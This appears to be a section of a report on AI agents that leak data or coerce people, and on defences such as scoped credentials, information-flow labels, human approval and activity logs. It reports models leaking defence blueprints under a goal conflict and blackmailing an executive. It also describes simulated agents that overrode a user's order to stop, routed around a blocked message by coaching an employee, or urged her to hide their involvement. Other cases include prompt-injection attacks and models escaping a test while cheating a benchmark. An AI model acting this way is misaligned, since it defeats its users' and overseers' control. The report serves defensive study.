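*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures this kind of oversharing. It gives a model a memory containing more than 100 personal details about an invented user. The model then carries out tasks in different settings, where each detail may be essential for some tasks but inappropriate for others. The worst of the leading models revealed up to 69% of details where they did not belong. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.1% on a single task, but it rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts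 five times. GPT-5 leaked different details on different runs, so one test without leaks is weak evidence that a model won't leak over months of use.

Telling the models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem. They tended to share everything or nothing, and a model that shares nothing can't do tasks that require personal information.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues, 2025) tests groups of agents that have to cooperate while each holds private information. That information is relevant to solving each of the 200 tasks, so an agent can't succeed just by staying silent. GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, even when explicitly instructed not to disclose it. Neither benchmark involved an attacker. Both sets of scores date from late 2025, and the companies have since released newer models.

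### Prompt injection

An outsider can use an agent's ordinary abilities to leak data. The stranger's email asking for the salary table could work only because the agent read untrusted text, could open private data, and could send messages outside the company. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that lacks any one of the three cannot leak data in this way, and many technical defences remove or restrict one of them.

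In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed such a flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. They showed that one email from outside the company could make Copilot send internal data to an outside server without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

Attackers have also used coding agents to find data to steal. In the 2025 s1ngularity attack, which Docker describes, they published malicious versions of a package that programmers use to build software. Once installed, the package ran a script that looked for credentials. If the computer had an AI coding agent, the script had the agent search for them. The attackers stored the stolen data in public repositories.

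An outsider manipulated the agent in this case, but this was not quite prompt injection, because the malicious script gave the agent orders directly, as a user would, and did not need to hide them in a document. The victim's computer was already running hostile software, so better judgement about incoming email would not have protected the agent.

Attackers can also plant instructions that tell an agent to destroy data rather than leak it. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker altered the official extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Q, to make it tell the assistant to wipe users' files and disrupt their cloud systems. A company that monitors only outgoing data could miss such an attack.

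### Leaking to reach a goal

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study also tested whether models would leak documents. In this test, the agent Alex worked for a military contractor and had access to confidential defence blueprints. Its goal was again to serve American interests, which conflicted with the company's new direction. Someone claiming to represent a rival company that shared Alex's goal then asked for the blueprints.

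The researchers tried to rule out self-preservation as a motive by making clear that the company would not shut Alex down or restrict it, and that leaking would not increase its influence there. Every model still leaked at least some of the time.

| Model | Runs in which it leaked the blueprints |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4.1 | 99% |
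| Claude Opus 3 | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 42% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4% |

A model's blackmail rate was not a safe guide to its leak rate. Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed nobody with the standard prompt but leaked the blueprints in 44% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed in most runs but leaked in only 17%. The two scenarios used different triggers, so the figures are not directly comparable.

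The goal conflict strongly affected whether models leaked. When Anthropic removed it and made no threat of replacement, the only leak was in one of Llama 4 Maverick's 100 runs. The wording of the goal also affected the leak rate. Claude Opus 4 leaked in 84% of runs when its assigned goal was individual autonomy, but in 2% when it was instructed to ensure that ethical principles guided all decisions.

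Forbidding the leak was much less effective. In a version with both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 leaked in 96% of runs. Adding a direct instruction not to disclose confidential information outside the company lowered the rate only to 75%. A similar instruction about personal affairs reduced blackmail more, from 96% to 37%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that leaking would violate confidentiality but that national security justified it.

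The models had no specific evidence that the request came from a rival company. Anthropic compares this to a person falling for a scam. An outsider who guessed an agent's goal could therefore exploit the agent with an open request, without hidden instructions.

Like the blackmail rates, these figures come from a contrived dilemma and do not predict how often agents leak data in real use. They are also old, and the three tests that showed the benefits of Anthropic's later training did not include this scenario.

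Outside such scenarios, models have harmed other companies. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Unlike those models, which broke in during a test, Alex gave away files that its employer had trusted it to read.

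### Leaking on ethical grounds

In the summer 2026 simulations by Lynch and colleagues, some models leaked information to stop what they took to be wrongdoing. In one scenario, an agent worked on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who was closing his start-up. Marcus asked the agent to tell investors that they would share $180,000. Company files showed that he had taken $35,000 for himself as a "consulting fee" and that the company's lawyer had told him not to send the notice until she approved the figure.

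In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices, later found stronger evidence that the figure was misleading, and passed facts from Marcus's files to the lawyer. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but while he was away it warned investors not to rely on the notice. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also contacted victims from the laptop, but they avoided posing as Marcus or sending documents. The researchers did not measure how often models did this.

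In a more complicated scenario, set in a fictional version of Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, a safety team's assistant with instructions to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". The company was about to publish a claim that its new model resisted a certain attack even with 150 examples in the prompt. Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed with 15.

Atlas raised this with the responsible employee, then the team leader and finally the company's leadership, who reviewed the concern and stood by the result. Atlas accepted the decision. But after the release, the employee resigned and the older test results disappeared from the shared drive. Atlas tried to email an external audit team, and the system blocked the message.

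Atlas then approached Jenny, a junior researcher who was afraid of losing her job. It told her that she did not have to act and warned her of the risks, but it also gave her a link to the evidence, said that outside researchers were relying on the claim, and promised her every document if she decided to go ahead. Eventually it helped her write an innocent-sounding question for a channel shared with other AI companies, and she posted it.

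No character had suggested going outside the company, but the setting made it an obvious possibility. Atlas could see both the audit team and the shared channel, and its earlier warnings had earned praise. Jenny also approached Atlas several times on her own. The case is still troubling because Atlas got around a block on its messages by having a person send one, and that person would have faced the consequences.

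Leaks by the models themselves were rare in this scenario. An automated judge found that models sent confidential information externally without authorisation in 9 of 260 runs, with 20 runs for each of 13 models. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six other models once each, and the remaining six, including Opus 4.5, never. This count excludes cases like Jenny's, because the researchers could not reliably detect coaching automatically. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed a journalist, then told Jenny to delete their conversation and not to admit any involvement.

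### Should an agent ever report wrongdoing unasked?

The main argument for allowing it is that silence can also harm people. An agent may be the only witness to a fraud, and the victims may lose their money before anyone else notices. Society often expects an employee in that position to speak up. If agents never do, a dishonest manager could use them to replace staff who might report him.

The first argument against disclosure is that the agent may be wrong. Lynch and colleagues point out that a disclosure is irreversible and can expose the user to serious legal risk, so they consider it safer for the agent to refuse further help. An agent may see only some of the relevant files and be unable to check them with anyone. Someone could also plant false evidence of a crime to make an agent release real documents. The espionage scenario suggests that this could work, since models gave blueprints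 to a correspondent whose identity they had not verified.

OpenAI and Anthropic both favour refusal in their rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, bars a model from pursuing additional goals, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality ...". Lynch and colleagues quoted this wording in July 2026, before OpenAI reorganised the document in October. The Model Spec also required models to refuse to help with illicit acts, so GPT-5.5 broke that rule when it helped Marcus deceive investors, and broke the rule against acting as an enforcer when it warned them.

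Anthropic's constitution is more permissive in principle. The version published in January 2026 says an AI might be justified in reporting severe misconduct to an appropriate outside party after exhausting other options. But it asks Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no established way of handling such reports. It also warns that a series of plausible steps may lead a model to an unusual action, and recommends the most cautious response available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue.

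Lynch and colleagues nevertheless find the constitution ambiguous in Atlas's case. Under the constitution, Claude should act as a conscientious objector when people use power illegitimately, for example by hiding material risks from the public or regulators. An objector can refuse to take part without telling outsiders, but refusal alone would not have corrected the published claim.

Contextual integrity does not settle the dispute either. The investors had a strong claim to an accurate figure because it was their money, but Marcus had given the agent access to his laptop so that it could work for him. Someone has to decide which norm takes priority, and the 2026 runs are a reason not to leave that decision to current agents. In the same scenario, GPT-5.5 sometimes refused to send the misleading notice, sometimes helped hide the payment, and sometimes exposed it.

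A company can make the choice easier by naming someone, such as a compliance officer, to whom its agents may report suspected wrongdoing. Such a report would be authorised and would not be a leak. It would help most when the company's leaders do not know about the problem, for example because one employee is deceiving the rest. It would have done little for Atlas, whose leaders had already heard the concern and dismissed it.

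## Which limits on access and data flow reduce the harm an agent can do?

Software that checks an agent's access and actions can prevent many leaks, whether they come from error, manipulation or the agent's own choice. In benchmarks, such checks stopped nearly all prompt injections, though some also kept the agent from finishing much of its work. The checks are weaker against coercion, because an agent can make a threat in an ordinary email to someone it is allowed to contact.

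### Whose login does the agent use?

A company can't restrict an agent, or find out what it did, unless its systems can tell the agent apart from people and other programs. Some agents sign in with an employee's password, and others share one account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys. Suppose again that the salary table turns up at an outside address:

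| How the agent signs in | What the log can show | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| With Tom's password | Tom's account sent the file, but not whether Tom or the agent was using it | Tom's login, which locks Tom out too |
| With an account that several agents share | One of those agents sent the file, or someone else who had the password | The shared account, which stops every agent that uses it |
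| With its own identity and a named owner | This agent's credential sent the file, and a particular employee answers for the agent | This agent's access alone |

Even when an agent has its own identity, a log entry shows only that someone used the agent's credential. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations protect poorly, share between agents or never change. A thief then acts under a trusted name, and the log looks normal. The agencies therefore recommend a registry of approved agents and keys. Systems should refuse any agent missing from the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running.

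The 2026 NIST draft by Booth and colleagues proposes a project that would build on existing standards, but it does not yet set any rules. These standards include SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems at once. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

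### Delegated tokens and the confused deputy

An agent with its own identity still works for other people, so the log should also record who asked it to act. A delegated token makes this possible. Under OAuth, the most widely used standard for delegation, Tom signs in and approves the agent's request, and the company's sign-in server gives the agent a token. The agent never sees Tom's password. An ideal token would record that Tom authorised the complaints agent to read his complaints folder, for this week's summary, until five o'clock. The company could cancel the token without affecting Tom's own access.

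Real tokens are usually less specific than what the user approved. Tom may approve "email the summary to my manager", while the token he grants allows the agent to send any email to anyone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, treats this as a separate problem from working out what the user wants. Even if every component enforces its own rules correctly, Tom's restriction can be lost when one component passes the request to another.

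Delegated authority gets harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that each delegation have an expiry time and a recorded chain back to its source, and that no agent be able to change its own privileges. Booth and colleagues list delegation as an open question, along with how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation.

Tokens that record the requester help with the confused-deputy problem, in which someone without the necessary privileges gets a privileged program to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. These actions raise no alarm because they appear in the log as a trusted agent's normal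 work.

The usual remedy is to check both the requester's and the agent's permissions for every action. If a system checks only when the agent starts up, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Checking the requester's permissions would also have protected the firewall logs in the agencies' other example, because the employee who asked for the clean-up had no right to delete them.

A token showing that Tom authorised his agent would not have stopped the stranger's email about the salary table. If the agent reads that email while working for Tom, the token is still correct, and Tom is allowed to open the table. The system has no basis for refusing unless it also tracks where the instruction came from or where the data is going.

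### Least privilege for agents

Least privilege is the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The rule is easier to apply to an ordinary program than to an agent, because the program's developer knows in advance what it will do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can act like almost any program, and that agents typically get the same tools for every task, whether or not the task requires them.

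One solution is to grant access task by task. An agent that summarises complaints would get the complaints folder instead of the whole mailbox, and would lose access once the summary was finished. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job ends. For high-impact actions, it recommends issuing a credential only at the moment of use.

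*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a monitor that controls an agent's access within a single coding task. The monitor grants access to particular files and commands, and can withdraw it based on the result of a test that the monitor itself ran. If the agent later tries to reuse the old access, the monitor refuses. The agent can't keep its access by writing that it's still needed, because only events the monitor trusts can change a grant.

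Short-lived credentials mainly protect against stolen credentials and access that someone forgot to revoke. They do less to stop an agent that misuses its access immediately, since it can leak a file or threaten an executive with one email.

Separating the right to read from the right to send provides more protection. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict controls on what passes between them. In the email-and-files company, one agent could search the mailboxes and a different one, with no access to files, could send messages. Neither agent would then have the full lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted text and an outgoing channel. The first agent could still pass the salary table to the second, but the company could check for it at that single handoff.

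A related idea is "least agency", from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. According to a sponsored post on the website of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, least agency extends least privilege by limiting what each agent and tool can do, how often, and where. A limit on frequency might have helped the software vendor whose agents uploaded more than a thousand internal screenshots and recordings, because each upload looked like routine work and only the total was unusual.

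### Why the limits have to sit outside the model

Telling an agent which tools it may use does not reliably stop it from using others. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models that could see tools they had no authority to use. Without any filter, their rate of unauthorised tool use was between 48.5% and 68.5%. Even after the researchers gave the models a list of permitted tools and prohibited all others, up to 37% of adversarial attempts succeeded.

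The rate of forbidden tool calls fell to zero when a separate program hid the forbidden tools from the model and checked every call. This follows from the design, since the model can reach tools only through that program. The result covers only forbidden tools, and an agent can still do a lot of harm with permitted ones.

Agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need, which *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to correct through instructions and training. Choosing less powerful tools would reduce accidents. But in Anthropic's blueprint test, a direct ban on leaking made little difference, which suggests that instructions are not a reliable safeguard.

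*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also describes a system that enforces a written policy on which tools an agent may use. Each rule names a tool and the conditions for using it. For example, a rule may let the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. The system checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows.

Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program then compares the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning it allows no new calls, and otherwise needs approval.

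In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email, which requests a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The drafting model proposes adding the tools for this, and the user approves. When the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The policy has no rule for sending email, so the system blocks the attempt, and the agent then posts the summary.

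Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent.

The system approved every expansion automatically in these runs to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore depends more on the drafting model's estimate of what each task needed than on the guarantee against silent expansion. When a security-conscious reviewer checked the first policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

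Strict permissions can cost more in other settings. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in environments with tightened security. Under a strict policy derived from NIST guidance, the median cost of a run roughly tripled on two closely examined tasks. Across 82 tasks, most of the extra cost came from those where the policy broke the usual solution. These tasks cost 2.59 times as much on average, while the others cost 1.14 times as much. A company can find the affected tasks by trying the usual solution under the new policy before any agent runs.

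### Information-flow control

A tool policy limits which calls an agent can make, but an email to a permitted address may still contain data that should not be sent there. Information-flow control labels data by sensitivity and origin, and blocks any action that would send it somewhere in breach of its label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind.

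Suppose the email-and-files agent has to help settle the pay dispute, and decides that the union's negotiator would settle faster with the salary figures. With reader labels like those in FIDES, the following would happen:

1. The agent opens the salary table. The software attaches a label listing who may read it: the personnel director, the finance director and Chris in finance.
2. The agent opens the minutes of a meeting about the dispute. Their readers are the finance director, Chris and the union's negotiator.
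3. The agent writes a draft that uses both. The draft's label is the intersection of the two lists, so only the finance director and Chris may read it. This applies even if the agent paraphrases the figures, because the software labels the model's output according to everything the model has read.
4. The agent tries to email the draft to the negotiator. Before the message leaves, the software checks that every recipient is on the draft's list. The negotiator is not, so the software blocks the email.

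A check on recipients would let the agent send a draft to Chris in finance, but not to a Chris who works for a supplier or to a stranger whose email contained a hidden instruction. The check works equally well against error, manipulation and deliberate leaks because it does not depend on the agent's reasons.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that operate a computer. When an agent reads restricted data, it gets a labelled reference, and a later message to an outside recipient counts as a disclosure. This catches a leak that the agent has split into harmless-looking steps.

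FIDES also labels data by whether an outsider could have written it. Its second rule prevents the agent from taking consequential actions, such as making a payment, once untrusted text has influenced its decision. Applied simply, this rule would block an email agent from taking consequential actions for the rest of the task after it read the first message from a stranger.

FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the text on without reading it. If it needs to know what the text contains, it can ask a second model that has no tools. The system can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so the answer can't carry an attacker's instructions. The main tests did not use this restriction because few tasks needed it.

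### What the labels cost

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent with no defence, once the researchers had removed wrongly scored cases. With label checks, none did. But the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks, even when nobody was attacking it:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
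| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four types fell from about 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES. Some of this loss occurred because the model confused variable names or opened untrusted data unnecessarily. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES, compared with GPT-4o's 41%. Today's models would probably do better still.

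Better models cannot recover all of the loss, because some tasks conflict with the rules. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule about untrusted text is meant to prevent. A company that wants an agent to pay invoices from its inbox has to relax the rule or have a person confirm each payment.

A newer system, FlowSeal, blocks less. Shim, Karim and colleagues (*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, 2026) designed it to defend against people who talk an agent into revealing someone else's private data without using prompt injection. They first tested an agent with elaborate privacy instructions. It leaked 1.9–3.0% of sensitive items under older attacks, but 43.8–75.6% under new attacks that disguised the request as ordinary shared work. The agent had instructions for handling requests for information, but it often did not recognise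 that it had received one.

FlowSeal labels each item using existing ownership records, and drafts inherit the labels of their sources. A program outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the draft with the protected records and decides whether to let it through. FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items across the researchers' tests. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, while the best instruction-based defence completed 75.9%. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, it reduced leakage under one attack from 34.7% to zero.

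These scores are not directly comparable with those for FIDES, because the tasks, models and attacks differ. But the designs suggest a reason why FlowSeal reduces task performance less. FIDES blocks a draft based on its label alone, while FlowSeal allows the draft if the separate model finds nothing protected in it. FlowSeal's guarantee is therefore only as reliable as that model's judgement. Shim and colleagues also assumed that the agent would not leak data on purpose, so their tests do not show how well FlowSeal would work against an agent that deliberately disguised the data.

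### What labels miss

Labels can be wrong. If someone pastes a database password into a message to the whole department, the message's label allows everyone there to read the password. Labels also don't help in the merger example, because the software would let everyone read a summary of facts that everyone is already allowed to know.

An outsider can also learn confidential information from what an agent does. If the agent reads a confidential plan to close a factory and then cancels the factory's deliveries, the supplier can guess the plan without seeing any of its text. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent such indirect leaks. Preventing them would mean blocking almost every visible action after the agent had read anything confidential.

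Labels stop applying to information once a person reads it. In the Atlas simulation, the system blocked the agent's email to the auditors, but Jenny later posted a question on the agent's behalf. Software that restricts an agent's tools doesn't restrict a person the agent has persuaded, unless the company applies similar checks to its staff.

The largest gap in information-flow control is that it may not stop an agent from making threats. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the affair was Kyle Johnson's own secret, so a sensible label would list him as a permitted reader, and an email to him about it would pass the check. Claude Sonnet 3.6's threat did not even mention the affair. The same label would have blocked the emails that other runs sent to his wife and to the whole company, so it could prevent the agent from carrying out this threat, but Johnson would have no way of knowing that.

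Labels may be more useful when a user wants help with coercion. Gemini could not have told the board member who wanted leverage over Raj what his personnel note said if the note's label had excluded her and the system had checked replies as well as emails. FIDES normally treats replies to the user as harmless, so a company would have to add that check, which would also protect the board paper in the junior analyst example.

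### When should a person approve an action?

Some actions are too risky to control with a rule alone, so a person should approve them. The Australian Signals Directorate says system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need this approval. Its examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. A person should also review any request to delete logs before it goes through.

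*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The system blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. *MasDrift* (2026) uses a written policy that specifies, for each tool, what the agent may use it on and whether it may do so now, only after a later approval, or never.

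A case from August 2026 shows why it matters that an agent's actions can be reversed. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had approved neither change. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to have a human review and approve what agents do.

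But people often approve actions they should refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. This approval fatigue makes each extra prompt less useful than the last.

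In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study designed to measure overreach, participants who approved actions step by step still allowed 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw.

Among the first 94 participants, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval did, although only 16 people wrote rules. All the rule-writers, including those recruited later, approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that still reached them. This figure is harder to interpret because their own rules determined which actions they saw.

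*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an action may not contain the information a person needs to decide whether to approve it. For example, "Send draft to Chris?" looks harmless to someone who does not know that the agent opened the salary table ten steps earlier. Information-flow labels could make approval more useful, since the prompt could warn that the draft contains salary data and that this Chris is not allowed to read it. The person would also see fewer prompts, because the software would ask only when the recipient was not allowed to see data with that label.

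Approval also fails if the agent can change the action afterwards. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends recording exactly what the person approved and enforcing that version. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that can do part of this by tracing which messages and approvals led to an action. Its rules can block an action that lacks the right approval.

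### Two approvers, human or automated

A single approver may have a motive to allow a harmful action. The board member who wanted leverage over Raj would have approved Gemini's message to him. A two-person rule, like the one many companies apply to large payments, would require consent from someone who had not made the request. It would be too slow for routine email, but a company could reserve it for messages that draw on personnel files, for bulk exports and for changes to the agent's own permissions.

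The Australian Signals Directorate suggests requiring several agents to agree when the stakes are moderate, and recommends human approval as well when they are high. Agreement among agents that run on the same model is a weaker check than agreement among people, because the agents may all make the same mistake or follow the same hidden instruction.

Limiting what an automated reviewer receives can reduce its exposure to the attacker. FlowSeal's content checker receives only the protected records and the proposed message, and returns one word, "safe" or "blocked". It never receives the conversation in which someone may have talked the agent into helping.

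Published error rates for such reviewers are scarce, and FlowSeal's figures don't isolate the checker's errors. Its leak rate of at most 3.3% is for the whole system. The checker's own miss rate could be higher, because the agent sometimes refuses before the checker has anything to examine. The rate of wrongly blocked messages is also unclear, because tasks can fail for many other reasons.

Reviewers that look for attacks in incoming text have done worse. Shi and colleagues tested three prompt-injection detectors on AgentDojo, and all three missed many attacks and flagged many harmless texts. FlowSeal's checker has an easier task because it can compare a message with the records it must protect.

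A reviewer looking for threats may miss one if it doesn't know the secret behind it. Sonnet 3.6's remark about Johnson's "personal considerations" would look harmless to a reviewer that had not read the emails about his affair. Giving the reviewer those emails would help it recognise the threat, but would also give another system access to the secret.

### Coercion and leakage compared

The benchmarks in this research measured leaks, unauthorised tool use and prompt injection. None tested whether these limits reduce coercion, so the last column of this table is inferred from how each limit works.

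| Measure | Against leakage | Against coercion |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Prevents little alone, but lets the company trace a leak and cut off one agent | The same |
| Narrow, temporary access to data | Strong, since an agent can't leak what it can't open | Useful, since the agent finds fewer secrets to use as leverage |
| No right to send or publish | Strong, unless a person or another agent passes the data on | Strong against emailed threats and public attacks, but the agent can still threaten its own user |
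| Rules on permitted recipients | Strong against leaks to outsiders | Weak, since the target may be a colleague the agent must be able to contact |
| Information-flow labels | Strong against direct copying and paraphrase | Weak against the threat itself, but can prevent the agent from exposing the secret |
| Approval by someone other than the requester | Useful if the approver can see where the data came from | Useful if the approver knows enough to recognise a threat |

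Limiting an agent's access and controlling its outgoing messages are the best candidates for reducing both coercion and data leakage. Narrow access can't fully prevent coercion, because an agent can also use public information, as the agent MJ Rathbun did against Scott Shambaugh, or invent an accusation. In such cases the company has to control what the agent can send or publish.

A company can also reduce what an agent would gain from a threat. In the blackmail test, Johnson could apparently cancel the shutdown alone, so the agent only had to threaten him. If cancelling it also required a second person with no connection to the agent's work, the agent would have to coerce both people and would need a secret about each.

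## What can activity logs and decoys reveal about misuse?

Access limits can't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs, so a company also has to detect misuse. Activity logs can reveal that an agent opened the wrong files, wrote to a stranger or kept trying after a refusal. Decoys can reveal that it used a password nobody gave it. These methods work better against leaks than against coercion. Because misuse is probably rare, most alarms from even an accurate detector will be false.

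### What a log has to record

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of the records that agents leave. These logs can include every tool call with its inputs and results, the time it took, the permissions that applied, and messages to other agents. Some also include the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Either the agent's own scaffolding or a gateway between the agent and its tools writes the log. The gateway is safer for catching misuse because its record doesn't depend on software that the agent might be able to change.

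The log needs to record the contents of each tool call. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) found that metadata alone was not enough to detect attacks. An entry that records only when an email was sent looks the same whether the attachment is a lunch menu or the salary table. But a log with full contents also copies any company secrets in those calls, so it needs its own strict access limits.

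The agent must also be unable to edit the log. The software-update agent deleted firewall logs because its permissions allowed it. A hash chain makes edits detectable because each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry invalidates every later code. Ghifiardi (2026) used such logs to test decoys in *Optional Traps*, but warns that someone who can replace the entire log could recompute the codes.

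### Seven signals

For the email-and-files agent, these events would deserve attention:

| Signal | What it might look like | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside the task | Asked to file supplier invoices, the agent opens the personnel director's mailbox | One invoice is for a recruitment agency |
| A new recipient or destination | It sends an attachment to a domain the company has never written to | The company has a new customer |
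| Unusual volume | It opens 4,000 files in an hour, when it normally opens 200 | The auditors have asked for a year of records |
| Attempts after a refusal | The mail system blocks the salary table, and the agent pastes the figures into a new message | It took the block for a technical fault |
| Use of a credential not issued to it | It signs in to the payroll system with a password from somebody's inbox | The password's owner asked it to |
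| New accounts or permissions | It opens a password-reset link, or registers with an outside file-sharing service | A supplier shares its documents only through that service |
| A demand combined with private information about the recipient | It asks a director to postpone its replacement and mentions his affair | The personnel office has asked it to remind someone about a medical certificate |

Some of these events are much stronger evidence of misuse than others. Legitimate work routinely involves new recipients, but few legitimate tasks require a password that the agent found in an inbox.

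After a system blocks an agent's action, the agent's later attempts can be hard to connect to the blocked one. In the Atlas simulation, the system blocked the agent's email to the auditors, and the agent later gave Jenny an internal link to the evidence. Both events are minor, but a rule that tracked the evidence instead of the recipient would have connected them.

Threats are the hardest kind of misuse to find. When Claude Sonnet 3.6 referred only to Kyle Johnson's "personal considerations", its message contained no secret that software could search for. The log would still have shown that the agent had read emails about his affair before it wrote to him. But an agent that reads every mailbox has read something private about almost everyone, so this would be weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the agent normally had access to only a few mailboxes.

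### Building a behavioural baseline

A behavioural baseline is a statistical summary of an account's normal activity, which software uses to flag unusual activity. Over several weeks, the software counts events such as files opened and outside emails sent, and measures how much each count varies. It then scores new activity by its distance from normal. Suppose the agent sends 40 outside emails on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. A day with 90 is five standard deviations above average. The company chooses the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless days.

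According to Microsoft, administrators of Purview, its software for managing insider risk, can set fixed thresholds for scoring activity. For example, 10, 20 and 30 events a day on shared file sites could have a low, medium and high impact on the risk score. Purview can also compare people's activity with their own usual activity, or compare the data they have sent out over 30 days with the norm for their colleagues. The comparison with colleagues helps with sales staff, who write to outsiders far more than the average employee does.

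Even human staff are difficult to monitor against a behavioural baseline. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), each person's normal behaviour shifts over time, so analysts who know the organisation have to keep adjusting the baseline. Existing systems still produce far more false positives (alerts about harmless activity) than analysts can review.

Normal activity is harder to define for an agent than for an employee. The email-and-files agent might sort invoices on Monday and search a thousand contracts for the lawyers on Tuesday. A baseline wide enough to include both days would also let a large theft pass as normal. A sign-in at three in the morning is suspicious for an accountant but isn't evidence of misuse by an agent.

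When copies of an agent share an account, the account's total activity hides misuse by any one copy. If 50 copies each send 40 outside emails a day, the total is 2,000. One copy could send an extra 50, more than doubling its own count, and raise the total by only 2.5%. Giving each copy its own identity would make the change obvious.

Mistakes can also become part of the baseline. The agents that saved their screenshot workaround as a reusable skill repeated it more than a thousand times. A baseline that kept learning from their activity might soon have treated public uploads as normal.

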